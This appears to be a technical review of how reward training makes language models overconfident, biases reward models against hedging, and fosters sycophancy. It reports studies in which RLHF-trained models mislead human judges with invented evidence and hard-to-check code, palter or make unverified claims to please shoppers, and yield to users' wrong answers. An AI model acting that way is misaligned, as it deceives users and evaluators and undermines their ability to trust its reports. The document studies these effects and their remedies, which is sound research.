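Maximising reward makes the policy overconfident because expected reward rises linearly with the probability of A and is highest at 100%, whereas log loss is lowest at 70%. Lowering the log-odds of A by 3 would restore calibration and halve the log loss, but it would also lower the reward, so reward training does not favour it. Only the KL penalty keeps the probability below 100%. At β = 1, the policy gives A a probability of just 78%, but a sampled answer is then right only 61% of the time.

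The same calculation works for any question with two possible answers. If the better answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the reference model gives it probability $p$, its log-odds after training are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta\,(2p-1).$$

This grows with $p$, so the model is still more confident on questions it more often gets right. Because the order of the questions doesn't change, AUROC stays the same while the calibration error grows. In this idealised case, the model's confidence still contains the information about uncertainty, but on a distorted scale.

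The trade-off in the table also disappears if the developer changes how the model picks its answer. A program that always chose the original model's most probable answer would be right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the trained model, and the original probabilities would still be calibrated. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, suggest research on a similar approach, which keeps the model's probabilities calibrated and seeks reward when generating an answer. This is simple when the answer is a single letter, but for long answers, finding the most common meaning takes many samples, which is a practical reason to train the model to prefer it.

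### Base models and tuned models compared

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, which included RLHF, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was significantly worse afterwards. In a separate comparison on professional and academic exams, the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions. These results fit the example, where training leaves the top answer in place and inflates its probability.

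OpenAI kept its training method secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from RLHF. The plots also have the forced-choice problem because they use the probabilities of the answer letters.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested many more models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They ran more than 650 evaluations, varying the model, the questions and the style of answer. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, as the theory predicts.

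Most tuned models have gone through both supervised fine-tuning and some form of preference or reward training, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Nakkiran and colleagues did so for one model, Mistral-7B, by comparing the base model with a version after supervised fine-tuning and another after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the DPO step harmed calibration, though the evidence comes from a single small model from 2023.

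DPO sharpens probabilities much as reward training does. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected response widens, however wide it already is. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence after preference training to preference collapse, in which a model concentrates on the preferred kind of response and neglects the alternatives. This concentration then carries over to questions that have a right answer.

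Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. It also tests each tuned model without its chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, to check whether the format caused the pattern.

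| Average over six models | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Tuned model, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Tuned model with chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 |

The training therefore caused most of the harm to calibration, and the format caused only a little. The size of the effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B gained about five points of accuracy, and its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11. Gemma 3 4B gained almost nine points, but its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

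Forced choice could explain much of the change in the letter probabilities. But when the researchers asked the models to state a percentage instead, the tuned versions were still worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.61 against 0.39 for the base versions. This comparison is rougher because base models are poor at following such a request, as their high error suggests. Still, it suggests that the problem is not only in how a tuned model picks a letter.

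Xie and colleagues report a less clear-cut result. They took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on the same data, separately using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

| Qwen3-4B, average over seven tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
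|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to Xie and colleagues' theory, GRPO and DPO should have made the model more overconfident, but its ECE went down. They explain that accuracy rose while confidence stayed extreme, which automatically narrows the gap between the two. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the experiment weak evidence that reward training causes overconfidence. The model's probabilities were already close to 0 or 1 before the experiment began, so further sharpening would have been hard to detect.

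Extreme probabilities can make a confidence threshold less useful. The experiment used a question-answering system that looked up documents only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence scores fell between those values. With the supervised version, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so an operator could choose how often the system searched.

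### When supervised fine-tuning does the damage

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that supervised fine-tuning on instructions made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse, and that subsequent RLHF added no significant further damage, even after three passes through its data. This is almost the opposite of the usual account that RLHF causes the miscalibration. The study measured calibration on next-word prediction, on names in Wikipedia text and on MMLU.

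This is consistent with the theory, even though supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining. The theorem concerns the loss on the questions used to test calibration. If a model overfits a small training set, its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new questions rises, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The study's details fit that explanation. Calibration suffered most from training on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated from only 175 human-written tasks, so many of them were alike. A more varied set written by volunteers did less harm. On MMLU, the model trained on the volunteers' data was better calibrated than the base model after one pass and got worse only in later passes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, also limited the harm, presumably because it gives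 the model less freedom to memorise.

The finding that RLHF did little harm is harder to generalise. The model was already overconfident when RLHF began, so it had limited room to become more overconfident. If the policy in the 70/30 example repeated the same reward training, its probability for A would rise from 98% to 99.9%, and the gap would grow by only about two points. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which may have kept the policy close to its starting point. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the responses.

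The Mistral and LLaMA comparisons conflict less sharply than they seem to. Supervised fine-tuning can preserve calibration if its data is varied and training stops in time. Reward training pushes towards overconfidence even when training goes well, but the effect can be small if the optimisation pressure is low or the model is already overconfident.

### How tuned models judge their own answers

A model can also show overconfidence when it checks its own work. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, trained Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. The model solved new problems and checked each answer, labelling it "pass" or "fail". After training, its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the share of its wrong answers that it labelled "fail" dropped from 67.8% to 44.7%.

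The drop in the share of errors the model caught is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The model caught roughly 40 of about 59 errors before training and roughly 21 of about 47 afterwards. With numbers that small, the true drop could be anywhere from about 5 to 42 percentage points. The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, and the training pairs reflected correctness instead of raters' preferences, so raters' taste for confident prose can't explain the result.

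Another version of the model was trained only to check answers, using pairs that rewarded right verdicts over wrong ones. It too became worse at catching its own errors, labelling only 46.3% of them "fail", but it rejected far fewer correct answers, 4.3% instead of 13.4%. The reported rates imply that its verdicts were right about 88% of the time, up from 83% before training. This looks like the 70/30 example. More than four-fifths of the answers were correct, so "pass" was usually the better guess when the evidence was unclear. A model rewarded for right verdicts can learn to pass nearly all doubtful answers, including many with errors a user would want to know about.

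Tuned models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave each model a question and a proposed answer, and put the answer either in the assistant's earlier turn or in the user's message. They asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". On MMLU, this probability was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference was 18 points when the models stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

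The models' confidence was also incoherent. The researchers asked about all four options for each question. Only one option could be right, so the confidences should have added up to 100%. When the options appeared as the assistant's own answers, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the user's, it was between 135% and 243%.

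Sycophancy would have produced the opposite result, making models more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Sharpened probabilities alone don't explain this bias. Base models have no assistant's turn, so the same test can't be run on them, and it remains unclear whether reward training creates the bias.

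The finding does suggest a simple fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the ECE by 10 to 26 points on MMLU, depending on how the researchers asked. But some of that gain may be specific to the test. Three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all the answers would have reduced the error. The bias was smaller in most other tests, and the average gain was 6 to 8 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

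### Repairs after training

Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning can restore calibration, as the Qwen3-4B experiment showed, but its effect on accuracy depends heavily on the training data. The model's accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it on the original GSM8K solutions, but rose to 94.6% when they used correct solutions that the model had written itself. The training data covered the same seven kinds of task as the tests, including practice at judging answers, so calibration may improve less on unfamiliar tasks.

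A simpler method, temperature scaling, leaves the model's weights alone. Before a model converts its raw scores for the possible answers, $z_i$, into probabilities, the method divides them all by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same if the model always gives its top answer. Developers choose $T$ by minimising the loss on questions with known answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF model on several multiple-choice tests.

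The 70/30 example shows when a single temperature can work. Suppose the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model trained on raters who always choose the right answer. They prefer A to B on 70% of questions, so the difference in reward is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, which equals the original log-odds of A. Reward training multiplies those log-odds by $1+\beta$, and this factor is the same for every question with two answers, however likely the better one is to be right. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of $1+\beta$ therefore restores the original probabilities.

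Developers often lack labelled questions from the tasks their users bring, but they usually have the base model, whose confidence is better calibrated. Without labels, they can still choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence closest to the base model's. But the two models sometimes give the highest probability to different answers. If the base model gives answer A a probability of 30% and the tuned model ranks A first because of something it learned in tuning, matching the base model's confidence would make the tuned model underconfident.

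Tuned models often choose different options from their own base models. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that the median rate of disagreement across a pool of models was 28.9% on medical exam questions and 46.7% on mathematics questions. Leaving out all the questions where the two models disagree wastes information that could be used in the fitting. When the researchers gradually added these questions back, calibration improved until about half were included, then got worse. When they gave each question its own weight instead of counting all of them equally, calibration kept improving until every question was included.

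Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared pre-trained and tuned models by converting the signals at each layer into provisional answer probabilities. On questions where the two models agreed, their provisional answers stayed similar from layer to layer, and the tuned model mainly ended up more confident. On questions where they disagreed, the probabilities diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

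Dual-Align therefore uses two targets. Where the models' paths stay close, it mostly matches the final probabilities. Where they diverge, it gives more weight to how support for the answer is spread over the remaining layers, which tends to be less even in the tuned model. It then fits one temperature to both targets. On MMLU, this cut the ECE of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 2.9%. An earlier method that used only the questions on which the models agreed reached 7.8%, and ordinary temperature scaling with labelled answers reached 1.5%. Dual-Align helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model less, lowering its ECE only from 11.3% to 9.2%.

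All these methods inherit the limits of a single temperature. In the original version of the 70/30 example, where the reward equals the chance of being right, a temperature of 4.54 restores A's probability from 98% to 70%. The same temperature is wrong for easier questions:

| Chance that the better answer is right | Its probability after reward training | After a temperature of 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
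| 55% | 72% | 55% |
| 70% | 98% | 70% |
| 90% | 99.97% | 86% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 93% |

The reward difference between two answers is at most 1 here, but the log-odds of a nearly certain answer have no limit. Reward training therefore multiplies the log-odds by a smaller factor on easy questions than on hard ones. As a result, a temperature that makes the model well calibrated on a difficult exam would make it underconfident on simple facts.

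Real models can need opposite corrections on different tasks. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when tuned models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on a harder set of competition-style problems. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. A temperature above 1 would spread the samples more widely, which might help on the harder problems but would worsen the underconfidence on GSM8K. Developers can fit a separate temperature for each kind of task, but a dialogue agent would then have to identify the kind of question before it could report its confidence.

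## Why raters and reward models favour confident and persuasive answers

Reward training can concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers even when the reward is perfectly accurate, and real rewards also contain errors. Raters tend to mark down answers that express doubt, and a reward model can turn their mild dislike into a heavy penalty.

The vote about cake pans may have gone wrong because the voter preferred a confident tone for its own sake, or because the voter believed the wrong answer, an error that a minute with a calculator would have corrected. A reward model trained on many such votes can add another problem, overgeneralisation, if it applies the pattern it has learned to responses unlike any that raters saw. Developers need to know which problem they have, because giving raters more time reduces their errors but doesn't change their taste for confidence, and a reward model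 can overgeneralise even from careful ratings.

### How raters treat hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four collections of preference data for phrases that express uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", or certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Raters were biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of emphatic certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and when one text in a pair was plain and the other hedged, raters chose the hedged one 9% less often. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

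Part of this bias may be sensible. Zhou and colleagues also asked nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty. Answers with an expression of certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers with a hedge only 32%. A rater who can't check an answer will therefore do better to treat a hedge as a sign of error than to ignore it. But if a reward model learns the same rule, a policy trained against it can avoid the penalty by dropping the hedge and keeping the wrong answer. The tone then no longer helps anyone to spot errors.

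People read an answer without hedges as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent. The players saw only the opening words of each answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on answers that opened with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

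False confidence also had lasting effects. In another version of the game, players saw whole answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Marvin gave five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, then matched its tone to its accuracy for the remaining 30. Players made the right choice in only 86% of the rounds in which the tone was accurate, compared with 98% for a different group that had seen five hedged but correct answers early on. Each group had only 25 people, but the difference suggests that overconfidence damages trust for longer than excessive caution does.

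### How a reward model magnifies the bias

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model trained on those four collections. They gave it questions about capital cities, with responses built from 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain responses, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged responses predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The raters' actual preference was much milder, equivalent to a gap of a few tenths of a point. The comparison is rough, because the texts that raters compared differed in many other ways, which could have masked some of their dislike of hedging. But a policy is trained on the reward model's scores, not directly on the raters' choices. With these scores and β = 1, the optimal policy would cut the odds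 of a hedged response over a plain one by a factor of about 360. A model that hedged half of its answers before training would then hedge 0.3% of them.

Reward models have also given too much weight to other simple features, such as length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that reward model scores correlated very strongly with response length and reflected other features less, so raising the reward through PPO was difficult without making answers longer.

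### Confidence scores on identical answers

The clearest sign of overgeneralisation comes from numerical confidence scores, because reward models' training data generally contains none. Leng and colleagues took RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better (chosen) response and a worse (rejected) one. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached random confidence scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They compared the reward model's scores under four conditions.

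| Condition | One response | The other response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen | Rejected |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low confidence | Rejected, high confidence |
| Same chosen answer | Chosen, high confidence | Chosen, low confidence |
| Same rejected answer | Rejected, high confidence | Rejected, low confidence |

Without confidence scores, the reward models usually ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. They ranked the rejected response first far more often when it carried the high confidence score. When two copies of the same answer differed only in confidence score, the models consistently gave more reward to the high-confidence copy, even if the answer was a rejected one. A well-designed reward would give a rejected answer less reward when it expresses high confidence, since confidence makes a bad answer more harmful.

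Leng and colleagues found the bias in every reward model they tested, and also in a DPO-trained model, whose probabilities act as an implicit reward. It weakened but persisted when they removed the instruction that explained the scale. Their training data contained few if any numerical scores, so the reward models had probably extended a preference for confident wording, or for positive-sounding text in general, to numbers.

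### What the bias does to the policy

Models expressed more confidence after RLHF in two comparisons, as these rewards would lead us to expect. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The base and supervised fine-tuned models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF model did the reverse. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models to rate their confidence after answering common-sense questions. The models before RLHF gave a fairly wide range of scores, but their PPO and DPO versions gave mostly scores near the top of the scale.

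But higher confidence didn't always mean a higher calibration error. Leng and colleagues say that PPO made calibration worse in their main experiment, but their figures are more mixed. They tested Llama 3 8B on six sets of questions, both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning, and PPO lowered its ECE in nine of the 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B with direct answers, PPO raised the ECE on five of the six sets, though by less than two percentage points each time.

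Changes in accuracy explain the results for Llama. On GSM8K's mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Llama's average confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. The same calculation gives a rise in confidence in all 12 comparisons, but in most of them accuracy rose by more, which narrowed the gap between the two. Llama's confidence was still almost useless for finding its errors on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.52.

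### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, and neither needs questions with known answers. PPO-M is the retraining described earlier, which teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. It makes four versions of every pair in the training data, by giving the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ each a high confidence score $h$ and a low one $l$. The reward model then trains on the loss

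$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,h)-r(x,y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_r,l)-r(x,y_r,h)\big).$$

Each term compares two copies of the same answer, so the reward model can't lower the loss by favouring longer or more polite answers. The loss also never compares a chosen response with a rejected one, so PPO-M has to start from a reward model that can already distinguish the two.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence score from a response before scoring it, which gives a reward $\hat r$ that the number can't influence. It then compares this reward with a running average $\Delta$, which moves a tenth of the way towards the mean reward of each new batch. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy receives

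$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5).$$

In the main experiments the weight $w$ was 2, and the formula then simplifies to

$$r-\Delta=2s\,(\hat r-\Delta).$$

Higher stated confidence raises the final score of a response that beats the running average and lowers the final score of one that falls below it. Suppose the average is 1. At 90% confidence, a response that scores 2 receives 2.8, and one that scores 0 receives −0.8. At 50% confidence, both keep their original scores. At zero confidence, every response receives the average.

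Both methods reduced overconfidence at little cost in accuracy. These are the averages over the six sets of questions when Llama 3 8B answered directly:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The AUROC barely changed, so the models mostly became less confident overall and hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M's gains on GSM8K, described earlier, came with step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy was 2.73 points higher than that of a PPO run with the ordinary reward model and the same prompts asking for confidence, and 3.1 points higher than that of plain PPO.

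A version of PPO-M for DPO did more to make confidence informative. On the same GSM8K test, Mistral 7B reached an AUROC of 0.72 with this method, against 0.60 with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, and its accuracy was also higher.

The main weakness of PPO-C is that it uses an above-average reward score as a proxy for correctness. A reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so it isn't trained to make scores comparable across prompts. PPO-C may therefore train the policy to express low confidence in a correct answer to a hard question because it scores below the running average, or high confidence in a fluent but false answer to an easy question because it scores above it. PPO-M has a related problem, since a chosen answer can be wrong and a rejected one right. Leng and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping pairs with a large difference in quality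 where the data recorded one. In some mathematics data with small differences, for example, both responses had reached the same solution by different methods.

Another problem with PPO-C is that its reward isn't a proper scoring rule. For a given response, the reward changes linearly with stated confidence, so the policy gets the highest reward by stating 100% when its response is likely to score above average and 0% when it isn't. The formula doesn't make 70% the best confidence to state for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. Rewards based on known correctness are a more direct way to do that.

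Better calibration also came with lower conversation scores. As Leng and colleagues raised $w$ from 0.5 to 2, Llama's ECE on common-sense questions fell from 0.155 to 0.046. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn dialogue marked out of 10, fell from 8.03 to 7.87, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, fell from 14.7 to 13.7. Ordinary PPO scored 8.00 and 14.6 on the two tests. The differences are small, but they fit a trade-off controlled by $w$.

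### Removing the hedging direction

Two years later, some of the best reward models available still had the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark that Leng and colleagues used. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

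A reward model that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five reward models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6%.

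Fein and colleagues corrected this without retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the whole response as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf h$, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers collected these points for many hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $\mathbf p$ that roughly stands for hedging. They then removed the part of each new point that lies along it:

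$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p.$$

In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\mathbf h$, with weights $\mathbf u$. The correction subtracts $(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf p)$, the part of the score that comes from how hedged the response is. It also removes the contribution of any other feature that lies along $\mathbf p$.

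The correction reduced the bias in all five reward models without significantly lowering their accuracy on RewardBench 2. The models kept some preference about hedging, but it depended on whether they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. If they had, they scored plain answers above hedged ones, and if not, they scored the hedged ones higher. This is close to what developers would want from a reward for honest uncertainty, though a reward model's errors may differ from the policy's.

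This works only if the bias lies mostly along one direction. Fein and colleagues found that length bias did, while the preference for agreeing with users did not. The oldest of the five reward models they tested favoured long answers. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalised long answers even when they were correct. Changing the training data to remove a bias against hedging could overcorrect in the same way and train a policy to hedge everything.

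### Answers that raters cannot check

None of these corrections helps when raters mistake a wrong answer for a right one, because a reward model that accurately reproduces their judgments can still reward false answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure whether training makes this problem worse. Their results attracted wide attention but are now in serious doubt.

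The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming test, a model of the same size wrote a short program. They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 outputs from each model before RLHF and 250 after it, without knowing which were which.

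The judges worked under time limits, as many raters do. Readers had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and would have had to read at roughly five times normal speed to finish it. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely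 than true correctness did (0.49).

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

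True correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. On the reading task, judges were not much better than chance even before RLHF, and with one reward model they were worse than chance afterward.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the judges' comments and found that, after RLHF, the reading-comprehension model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one answer. Before RLHF, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that judges look for first. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the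 full set. The program written before RLHF failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled judges much less. On the reading task, the models' arguments became unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and judges more often said they were unsure. The researchers took the gain in accuracy as a sign that their training code worked.

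Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined that code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They fixed the bugs in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they do dispute that these experiments demonstrate it.

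The percentages in the table are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The method is still a good test for the problem because it compares judges' approval with correctness. A developer who looked only at approval would have recorded an improvement in all three cases.

### Claims that no longer follow beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case in which users cannot check an answer when they rate it. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to contradict it.

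Their main test is a simulated shop. A user wants a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices, while the assistant has the specifications. In each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the specifications showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction.

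| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common. Before RLHF, when the assistant claimed that a product had the feature, the information it had confirmed this 73% of the time. After RLHF, the figure was 39%, close to the 33% for an assistant that always claimed the feature. The claims were now almost useless to the user, yet more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, far more than before training.

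To find out whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it knew, Liang and colleagues measured its beliefs separately. They put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and took the probability $p$ that it gave to the statement being true. With $y=1$ when the assistant claimed the statement was true and $y=0$ when it claimed it was false, they defined a Bullshit Index:

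$$\mathrm{BI}=1-\big|\mathrm{corr}(p,y)\big|.$$

The index is near 0 if a model's claims closely follow or reliably contradict its beliefs, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model's beliefs remained mostly accurate but its claims reflected them less. Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of belief, especially after reward training. But if the conclusion is right, temperature scaling and similar methods can't solve the problem, because they adjust the model's probabilities without changing its claims.

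The shop setting makes deception unusually rewarding, because a user who hears good news about the cheapest product will be pleased until they receive it. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, RLHF made each of four misleading habits more common by only about 8% to 10%. A language model judged these habits, and its ratings matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. The human raters often disagreed with one another, so the small increases are somewhat uncertain.

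One of the habits was using vague qualifiers, such as "may help in some cases", which also became more common in the shop. This can be consistent with the finding that raters dislike hedges, because a hedge such as "I'm not sure it has an 8K screen" gives the user a reason to check, whereas a vague qualifier lets the assistant keep the impression favourable without committing itself to anything.

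The most harmful habit after RLHF was paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Paltering became 57.8% more common in the shop. Liang and colleagues estimated that the loss it caused in the benefit users got from their purchases grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same. Paltering is hard for raters to catch, even with plenty of time and the specifications in front of them, because every sentence can pass a fact check and they have to notice what the assistant left out.

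## How training on approval can increase agreement with users' errors

Raters sometimes reward a response for agreeing with the user, much as they reward a confident tone. Suppose a user asks whether they are right that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. It doesn't, but a rater may prefer a response that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. Training on such choices can make a model more sycophantic. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the raters favour agreement, which varies between datasets, and on how readily the model agreed with users before reward training.

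### Early evidence

In 2022, Perez and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user introduced themselves, gave a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and asked a multiple-choice question about it. Large pretrained models already tended to choose the user's view, and RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). A later run of one of these tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy, so the result may not hold for every model.

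Opinion questions often have no right answer, so it is hard to say when agreement is a fault. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on tasks where the user's view should make little or no difference. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematics solution if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants also discussed it under that poet's name, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

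The fact that all five assistants learned from human feedback doesn't by itself show that the feedback caused their sycophancy, so Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model used these features to predict which response the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

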